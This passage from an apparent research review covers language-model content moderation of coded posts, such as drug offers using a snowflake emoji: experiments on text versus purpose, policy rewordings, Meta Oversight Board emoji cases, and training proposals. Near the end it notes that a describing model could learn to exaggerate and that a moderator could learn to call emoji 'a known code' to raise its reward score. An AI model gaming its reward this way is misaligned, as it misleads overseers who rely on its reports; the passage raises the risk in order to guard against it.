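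An instruction to follow the law may be enough to make a model disregard other considerations. Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the law against justice in the particular case. The models, when told to follow the law, largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found something similar when they gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decision, but a more sympathetic portrayal of the defendant didn't.

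These findings seem to conflict with those of Nunes and colleagues, whose models resembled people quite closely. The most likely explanation is that one study set the rule's text against justice to a defendant, which comes from outside the rule, while the other set it against the rule's own aim of keeping a restaurant quiet, which the prompt stated. A moderation prompt, like Katz and Zamir's instruction, tells the model to apply the rules. It resembles the restaurant case only if the policy states its aims.

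A literal reading is also narrower than what lawyers usually mean by following the text. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, explains that textualist judges look for a rule's ordinary meaning, as members of the public would understand it, and gives the example of whether "vehicle" should include skateboards. A textualist could reasonably ask whether people who buy drugs treat a snowflake as a name for cocaine and, if they do, flag the post without mentioning the rule's aim. The review adds that leading models partly agree with people about ordinary meaning but can give an implausible answer when they have to choose between yes and no, as many moderators do.

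These studies show that ordinary models already give some weight to a rule's purpose, which a reward for keeping to the policy text could remove. However, none of the studies trained a model, and none of the cases involved coded language or a person who had chosen the wording to get past the rule.

### An experiment that could decide it

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how moderation models trained with and without a reward for keeping to the policy text handle coded posts. The hypothesis currently rests on arithmetic, on how training works in general and on experiments with dogs and parrots. The experiment would not be especially difficult, since open models, GRPO software and lists of coded terms are all available.

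Researchers would train two copies of one base model on the same posts, with the same labels and the same four weights, and change only the rubric. The labels should follow the aim of each rule. For one copy, the judge model would accept any clear argument that described the policy correctly, including an argument from the rule's aim, while for the other it would give high scores only to reasons that the policy's wording supports. Removing the rubric from one copy would make a poor comparison because that model's reasoning might become shorter as well as less literal. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes prompts that use legal principles of interpretation to limit a model's discretion in applying rules, and researchers could adapt them to set each judge's strictness. Before training, they should use handwritten examples to confirm that the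 two judges disagree only about arguments from a rule's aim.

The test posts would come in sets of three: a plain violation, a coded version of it, and a harmless lookalike. One set could contain an offer that names cocaine, the snowflake version of that offer, and the ski resort's post. Some of the codes should be new, so that the models can't have learned them from published lists, and human readers should confirm that they can understand them.

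Each model would judge every post under two versions of the policy. The first bans posts that name a drug and offer it for sale, and the second bans any offer to sell a drug. If the strictly trained model misses the snowflake offer only under the first version, the wording is the problem. If it misses the offer under both, it has probably failed to decode the post. Researchers should also repeat part of the test with the rule inside a long policy, to measure how many misses the surrounding rules cause.

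A model's ability to decode posts needs to be measured in a separate session, with no policy in the prompt. The model would say what each post means, and graders who know the codes but not which model wrote each answer would mark it. The test should include the harmless posts, because a model that learns to expect codes may start finding them in posts that have none. The reasoning a model gives with its verdict is a poor substitute for this test, because the rubric has rewarded the model for how that reasoning looks.

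The table shows how to interpret the main possible results for the strictly trained model, relative to the other one.

| Result on the test posts | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Decodes as well, but clears more decoded violations under the "naming" rule only | The hypothesis is right |
| Decodes fewer coded posts | The reward discourages inference itself |
| Misses more plain violations too | The model has become more lenient in general |
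| Misses more coded violations and flags fewer lookalikes, under both rules | The model has become more cautious about possible codes, whatever the wording |
| Flags more coded violations with no more false alarms | Closer reading helps |

Training another pair of models on labels that follow the policy's wording would test the worked example's prediction that literal labels make models miss more evasion than a strict rubric does. It would also show whether using both is worse than using either alone.

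The test would need several hundred coded posts. Suppose the strict rubric changed the model's decision from flag to clear on 20 per cent of decoded offers, and from clear to flag on 10 per cent. Researchers would need about 230 decoded offers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the models decode 60 per cent of the coded posts, researchers would have to write nearly 400 posts. They would also need several training runs for each reward, because two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different models.

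The result could depend on the choice of base model. Claude 3 Opus, for example, seldom found a violation when only a rule's purpose had been violated, and not its text. A model like this already gives purpose little weight, so even a very strict reward for keeping to the text might appear harmless. Before training, researchers should measure how each candidate model weighs text and purpose, and they should run the experiment on at least one that gives purpose substantial weight.

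## How can policies and training be changed so that coded violations count?

A platform can reword its rules without waiting for that experiment. Rewording is a quick remedy for coverage failures, because a policy-conditioned moderator applies the new text to the next post. Decoding failures need a glossary, more context or different training.

### Four versions of the drug rule

The rule currently reads: "Posts that name an illegal drug and offer it for sale are not allowed." A policy team could change it in four ways:

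1. Add a list of code words: "Names include 'snow', ❄️, '420' and 'w33d'."
2. Define the offence by its function: "Posts that offer an illegal drug for sale, by any name or symbol, are not allowed."
3. Keep the sentence and add its purpose: "This rule exists to keep drug dealing off the platform."
4. Keep the sentence and add paired examples: "Not allowed: '❄️ in town till Sunday, message for menu.' Allowed: '❄️ all weekend, message for rates.'"

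No one appears to have tested these versions against each other, so the judgements in the table rest on argument and on related experiments.

| Version | Staleness | Length | False alarms | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of code words | Stale once sellers change codes | Grows with every code | Likely for words with ordinary meanings | Exact, but shows dealers which codes to drop |
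| Definition by function | Lasts as long as the ban | 16 words | Depend on how well the model decodes | Clear about the banned act |
| Statement of purpose | Lasts as long as the ban | 24 words | Hard to predict | Weak, because users must guess how far the aim reaches |
| Paired examples | The codes date, the contrast lasts longer | Under 20 words per pair | Probably fewer, if the pairs are good | Helpful, but easy to write around |

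Only the list version gives the meanings of particular codes, so it helps with decoding as well as coverage. But the list can get too long. Zhao's dictionary of altered Chinese words had 2,067 entries, and a drug list of that size, at five tokens an entry, would take more than 10,000 tokens, which is about the longest policy for which OpenAI expects reasonable results from gpt-oss-safeguard. A model may also treat the list as complete and allow any code that isn't on it, which may be why incomplete taxonomies sometimes lowered accuracy in Firoozfar and colleagues' tests.

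Defining violations by function makes the policy cover coded posts without mentioning any code. The definition doesn't help a model decode them, but if the model works out what the snowflake means, the policy's wording gives it no reason to clear the post.

If a rule also states its purpose, it may be unclear whether that sentence extends the rule to every post that serves drug dealing or only explains why the rule exists. The models that Nunes and colleagues tested gave purpose very different weights, so two moderators could read the same text differently, and so could users. It is safer to use a stated purpose to justify exceptions, such as leaving up a news report that quotes a dealer's advertisement.

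The paired examples show the model both a coded offer and the kind of post it might confuse with one. But this pair differs mainly in "menu" and "rates", so a model could learn that "menu" makes a post a violation. Any dealer who read the examples would write "rates" instead. Better pairs would differ in something that matters, such as whether the account belongs to a ski resort. OpenAI's sample spam policy includes a different kind of useful lookalike. It marks the message "HeLLo CLICK here FAST." as allowed, which shows the model that odd formatting alone isn't spam.

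The definition by function works best of the four as a published rule. A few pairs can go with it, but the list of codes works better as a separate glossary that staff can update daily. Many coded posts are ambiguous, so the policy also needs an instruction for unclear cases. The instruction in the sample spam policy is to lower the severity by one level and seek clarification. A platform might prefer to send a possible drug offer to a reviewer.

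Whichever version a platform chooses, it should test the new wording on both coded offers and harmless lookalikes. In Chance and Chang's audit, a clause protecting reclaimed slurs also made ShieldGemma more lenient towards derogatory posts, an effect that a test on only one kind of post would have missed.

### What Meta's policies say about coded language

Meta already has general and specific clauses on implied meaning. The introduction to its *Community Standards* says that the company may remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when additional context allows it to reasonably understand that a post breaks the rules. This gives Meta a published basis for removing coded posts, but it doesn't specify how much context is enough.

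Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy covers "coded statements where the method of violence is not clearly articulated", but only if the post combines a threat signal with a contextual signal, each from a published list. A drug rule could use the same structure. A snowflake emoji with an invitation to message the seller would be one signal, and a reply asking for the price of a gram would be another.

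Requiring the second signal raises precision but lowers recall. In the earlier example of snowflake posts, one moderator flagged 160 of 200 drug offers, along with 196 harmless posts. Suppose the second signal is present in three quarters of the flagged offers and a tenth of the flagged harmless posts. Requiring it would leave 120 offers and about 20 harmless posts. Precision would rise from 45 to 86 per cent, and recall would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. This requirement might suit automatic removal, with a person reviewing the other flagged posts.

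Human reviewers have misread Meta's rules on implied meaning. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) concerns a Facebook post that depicted ethnic Serbs as rats. About 40 moderators decided that it didn't violate the hate speech policy. The board inferred that they had consistently read the policy as covering only explicit comparisons.

The wording was much less of an obstacle in the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), a decision on two posts from May 2025. A Brazilian user posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey, with text labelling the men as the football clubs Barcelona and Real Madrid and referring to rising Brazilian players. The caption was a monkey emoji. In Ireland, a user replied to a video that condemned racism, saying they looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkeys, again using the emoji.

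Meta's public rule bans dehumanising comparisons "in written or visual form" and gives comparisons of Black people with apes as an example. Its internal guidance includes a non-exhaustive list of emoji that can signal such comparisons, including the monkey. Meta does not treat any emoji as a violation in itself and tells reviewers to consider the whole post and the discussion around it. The board found the rule clear enough for users. Meta left both posts up despite having this guidance and a rule that covered them.

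Meta's classifiers detected the two posts but took no action. They labelled the Brazilian post harmless and couldn't confidently identify the language of the Irish comment, which was in English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the comment, but Meta didn't prioritise either for human review. When the users appealed, reviewers kept both posts up. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance on emoji, and problems with language and software. In the Brazilian case, a routing fault had sent the post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Meta removed both posts only after the board selected them.

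Meta told the board that it now uses language models as a second check on some enforcement decisions, mainly for content that another system has flagged for removal. It did not use them in these two cases. Used this way, a language model can keep a harmless post from being removed, but it can't catch a coded violation that the earlier system cleared. To catch more of those violations, Meta would also need to have the model review a sample of cleared posts, such as those with many user reports.

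The board didn't ask Meta to treat the monkey emoji as hateful everywhere. It reviewed the 150 public Facebook and Instagram posts using the emoji that drew the most engagement over a year, and most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some posts used the emoji to dehumanise them and others used it to report racism, while some users who appeared to be Black used it as a joke. Context can also clear a disputed phrase. Axios' *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation* (2024) reports on three posts containing "from the river to the sea". The board found signs of solidarity with Palestinians in the posts but no call for violence or exclusion, and left them up.

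Gaps between policies can do as much harm as gaps within a single policy. The board asked Meta to coordinate its hateful conduct and bullying rules to better protect people targeted by hate campaigns that don't name them. Meta replied in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) that it already does this. Board member Julie Owono disagrees in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins* (2026), arguing that Meta falls back on its hate speech rules in such cases and that these rules aren't sufficient on their own.

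### Describing a post before judging it

Another remedy is to have one model describe the content and another apply the policy to the description. Ahmed and colleagues do this in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, the Meta system for misleading advertisements. The first model writes a summary of 200 to 400 words for the advertisement and another for the page, and is instructed not to make the decision itself. The second model receives only the summaries and the policy, not the original images, video or text.

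For the snowflake post, a good description might read: "The writer offers something for sale until Sunday. The snowflake and the word 'menu' suggest cocaine." The judging model then only has to decide whether the rule covers that offer. A platform can check the description, as it can LPG's written stages, to tell a decoding failure from a coverage failure. But if the description mentions a winter trip and a restaurant menu, the judging model cannot recover the meaning.

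The describing model receives a reward of 1 only when the judging model's verdict is correct. Ahmed and colleagues train the describing model on groups of 16 descriptions of each item, then retrain the judging model on the improved descriptions and repeat the cycle. The table shows how much each step contributed.

| Set-up | F1, legitimate advertisements | F1, misleading advertisements |
|---|---|---|
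| One model with the policy in its prompt | 64.1% | 91.8% |
| Two models, no training | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Judging model trained | 74.2% | 92.5% |
| Judging model trained, synthetic summaries added | 74.8% | 92.7% |
| Both models trained over three rounds | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| As above, with no real violations in the training data | 78.2% | 93.6% |

Dividing the task made almost no difference until the researchers trained the models. Even then, F1 for legitimate advertisements fell to 72.3 per cent after the second round before rising to 79.3, so a platform that stopped after two rounds would have been worse off than if it had stopped after one.

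The study covers a single task and didn't test coded language. Its reward could help with coded posts, because a description that leaves out the cocaine will often lead to the wrong verdict and score 0. But if the judging model applies the naming rule literally, the reward could also encourage the describing model to exaggerate by claiming that the seller "names cocaine". The experiment's only restraint on such behaviour was a penalty for drifting from the original model. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a separate reward for accuracy may be useful where descriptions contain invented details, which seems likely with coded posts.

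The system costs more to run because every post needs two model calls. The researchers designed it for a smaller, cheaper judging model but used the same large model for every role in their tests, so they have not yet demonstrated the saving.

### A library of decided cases

A platform can also let earlier decisions take the place of the written rule. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that compares each new post with a library of posts that moderators have already labelled. It works in four steps:

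1. A model called NoteCap extracts six to eight suspicious passages in their original wording, a short account of the main claim, the topic and the style of expression.
2. Another model turns this record into a list of numbers, so that similar posts end up close together.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in the library. A case votes for its own label only if its similarity to the new post, s, is at least that case's threshold, τ.
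4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

When the policy changes, moderators find and relabel the affected cases in the library, but the models stay the same. The system compares each post with these cases and doesn't use the written rules, so it can't clear a post because of a rule's wording. It can also match a coded offer without a definition of the snowflake emoji if the library contains a similar offer with the right label. If a seller swaps the snowflake for a new emoji but keeps the rest of the sentence, the old case may still match.

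The thresholds limit this advantage, because Lu and colleagues set higher ones for cases whose harm is implicit, to avoid flagging safe posts. Suppose the snowflake post has a similarity of 0.88 to a stored cocaine offer, whose threshold is 0.92, and 0.81 to a stored ski advertisement, whose threshold is 0.75. The cocaine offer is the closer match, but only the ski advertisement meets its threshold and counts toward the decision, so the post stays up.

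The researchers collected 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about antagonism between men and women and set aside 5,000 for the test. Expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. The researchers then introduced four exemptions, such as for legal education and factual discussion of one individual, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 per cent and its average recall from 83.9 to 82.8. Class-RAG is an earlier system that gives retrieved examples to a fine-tuned model. Its precision fell from 79.5 to 66.0 per cent and its recall from 78.6 to 66.1.

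This is good evidence that relabelling cases can keep up with a new policy. However, Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the competing models on the revised labels, and without retraining those models were bound to fall behind. The exemptions also only lowered risk levels, whereas a platform facing a new code needs to start flagging posts that it used to clear.

CaseLaw was not tested separately on coded language either, although many of the posts relied on sarcasm or implied attacks on a group. In another test, on comments from braincels, a Reddit forum for incels, it had a precision of 87.9 per cent and a recall of 90.3 per cent. Its members use a lot of in-group slang, but the results don't show how CaseLaw handled the comments that contained it.

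On a balanced sample, CaseLaw found 64.6 per cent of unsafe posts when it compared their raw text, 72.5 per cent when it compared summaries and 85.2 per cent with NoteCap. Summaries can drop the words that reveal a risk, which is a concern for systems that pass on only a description. The model writing the description could avoid this by quoting suspicious words and emoji alongside its interpretation. However, NoteCap's lead can't all come from the original wording, because the researchers had also trained it on 100,000 annotated posts.

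Building the library takes a lot of skilled labour. Twenty senior moderators labelled the initial cases, and their colleagues double-checked a tenth of the work in each round. The average F1 across risk levels was 64.0 per cent with 1,000 cases and 83.8 per cent with 40,000. F1 dropped to 69.5 per cent when three quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates, so adding 100 variants of one snowflake advertisement would not help much. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6 to 51.4 per cent. Coded violations are rare in ordinary traffic, so moderators would have to collect them deliberately to keep the library balanced.

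Users would also have less notice of what is prohibited, because they can read a rule but not 40,000 decisions about other people's posts. Each case contains a written rationale, and a platform could publish a selection of these rationales with the names removed. The published rule would also need to match the library of decisions, or users would be following one policy while the system enforced another.

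### Glossaries and people who know the code

A glossary helps with decoding, however the moderator is designed. The people a code targets often notice it first. CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, submitted *policy recommendations regarding meta oversight board cases involving coded language* to the Oversight Board for its emoji cases. The submission lists "juice", "tiny hat" and nine emoji that people use against Jews in English and Arabic posts. The posts in the board's cases used one of the nine, the monkey, against Black people.

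A bare list of symbols and meanings would therefore cause errors. A useful entry would give the coded meaning, the ordinary meanings, the languages and communities that use it, the signs that distinguish these meanings, and the date someone last confirmed it. The software could look up the terms in each post and add only the matching entries to the prompt, so the policy itself would stay short. That would work for the snowflake, but a simple lookup would miss scrambled words and codes nobody had entered.

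The evidence for this is indirect. Fillies and Paschke's example sentences and de Kock and colleagues' example posts helped models explain coded terms, but neither study tested the models' verdicts under a written policy. De Kock and colleagues also found that examples made most models detect in-group language too readily. Entries for harmless meanings may reduce this problem, but no one has reported testing that. Advocacy groups can disagree about what a phrase means, so a platform should review their entries before adopting them.

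Some coded language cannot be detected with a glossary alone. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied 13,780 posts with high evasion scores from about 721,000 Reddit discussions of climate change. They distinguish euphemistic labels, which general readers can recognise, from misused scientific jargon, which takes subject knowledge to detect. Expert detection of misused jargon was associated with a 16.5 per cent reduction in harm, while recognising euphemisms brought no such reduction. They recommend educating users about euphemisms and employing specialists to detect misused jargon.

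In that study, language models assessed the harm and agreed substantially with a consensus of experts (kappa = 0.73). The study examined how expertise changes algospeak's effect on its audience, but didn't test whether experts improve a moderator's verdicts. Its distinction is still useful for deciding where to spend money. Many people can explain a common drug emoji, but a post that misuses pharmacology to promote a dangerous dose may need a pharmacist to explain it.

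### Training on coded and plain versions together

The three remaining remedies change how a moderator learns. All are proposals, and no published test shows whether any of them raises recall on coded violations.

One way is to train the model on pairs of posts that make the same offer, one in plain words and the other in code, and give both the same label. The model would learn that replacing "cocaine" with a snowflake emoji doesn't make an offer acceptable. Each pair also needs a harmless post that resembles the coded one but has the opposite label, because otherwise the model could learn to flag every snowflake.

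The pairs can share a label only if the policy covers both posts. If annotators mark the snowflake offer as a violation of a rule against naming drugs, the model may learn to disregard the wording, and the platform will find it harder to change the model's behaviour by editing the policy later. CoPE's contradictory training suggests a way round this. The same posts can appear under two clear policies:

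| Post | Policy bans only offers that use a drug's ordinary name | Policy bans offers by any name or symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Offer that names cocaine | Violation | Violation |
| The dealer's snowflake post | No violation | Violation |
| The ski resort's snowflake post | No violation | No violation |

The model has to use the policy to label the middle row correctly, and it has to decode the two snowflake posts. A model that always flags snowflakes would mislabel both snowflake posts under the narrow policy and the ski resort post under the broad one.

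A training team could also penalise the model when its scores for the plain and coded versions differ. Suppose the model gives the plain offer a violation probability of 0.95 and the coded one 0.35. Raising the coded score to 0.95 would remove the penalty, but so would lowering the plain score to 0.35. The team should therefore use the penalty alongside correct labels, not instead of them.

Writing the pairs takes the most work. A model may be able to help, since Ahmed and colleagues' system used one to generate difficult examples, both violations that look harmless and harmless items that look like violations. Even with no real violations in its training data, the system performed nearly as well as the full version. But those examples concerned misleading advertisements, and a model can't be relied on to come up with the code that dealers will use next month. People who know the current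 slang would have to supply new terms and check that the coded versions are understandable.

Supervised training would probably have to come before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can't teach the model a code that it never decodes in any rollout. Supervised examples that spell out what coded posts mean could get the model to decode at least some of them.

### Labels from people who know what the post means

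Another proposal is to have policy authors label coded posts after someone explains the code to them. They know the rule's purpose and can decide whether it covers the post, while a hurried reviewer may not recognise the code.

In the monkey emoji cases, Meta told the Oversight Board that it trains its classifiers on reports that human reviewers have judged. Reviewers had wrongly cleared both posts, so without the board's intervention the posts could have entered the training data as examples of harmless speech. The board recommended that Meta audit that data and regularly update it with new hateful uses of emoji.

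Meta said it would carry out the recommendation in full. It said it generally updates its training data every day and promised to consider sharing findings with the board in confidence. Daily updates keep the examples recent, but they don't correct labels that were wrong from the start. Meta also plans to add samples of content that its more advanced AI has acted on. Those samples may teach the classifiers codes that the AI recognises, but they won't include coded posts that the AI clears.

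Policy authors have little time, so they should concentrate on posts where ordinary labels are most likely to be wrong. For example, they could review 200 posts that contain a glossary term but that reviewers have cleared. If 10 turn out to be violations, the error rate among such posts is probably between 3 and 9 per cent. The policy authors could then correct the labels and use the mistakes to revise the guidance for reviewers.

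Labelers should base training labels on information that the moderation model will also receive, including the glossary and the replies if the system supplies them. A labeler who has read a seller's private messages may correctly label "❄️ this weekend" as an offer of cocaine, but a model given only that message can't distinguish it from a post about skiing. Training on that label would teach the model to flag harmless uses of the snowflake emoji.

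### Rewarding a justified inference

The last proposal changes the rubric that a judge model uses to score a moderator's reasons. A strict rubric accepts only what the policy says. A better one would also accept an inference about the post as support, provided that the moderator does four things:

- It states what the coded words or emoji probably mean.
- It points to evidence in the post, its context or the glossary.
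- It explains how the decoded post meets a clause of the policy.
- It considers the most likely innocent meaning.

This rubric still rewards fidelity to the policy's text. For the snowflake post, the moderator could earn full marks for inferring that the seller is offering cocaine and then applying the ban on offers "by any name or symbol". It would lose marks for inventing a ban on snowflakes. The model can infer a post's unstated meaning without adding rules to the policy, so users have no less notice of what is banned.

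The change could matter even when every rollout reaches the wrong verdict. Suppose eight rollouts clear the snowflake post, but two of them recognise that it may be offering cocaine, while the other six don't mention the drug. A strict judge that treats the inference as speculation can make the model less likely to mention it. If the new judge instead scores those two rollouts 0.7 and the other six 0.4, and the other rewards are equal, GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58 respectively. Training then reinforces the correct interpretation, although the model still has to learn to act on it.

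A lenient judge may accept a plausible but false inference, and the model may learn to call every unusual emoji "a known code" because the phrase raises its score. Giving the judge a policy author's record of the intended meaning would help it tell a correct inference from a guess. Harmless posts that resemble coded ones should be scored the same way, with full marks for reasoning that considers whether "snow" means cocaine and rejects that reading because the account belongs to a ski resort. The judge shouldn't require this discussion for every mention of snow, or the model will learn to search ordinary posts for drugs.
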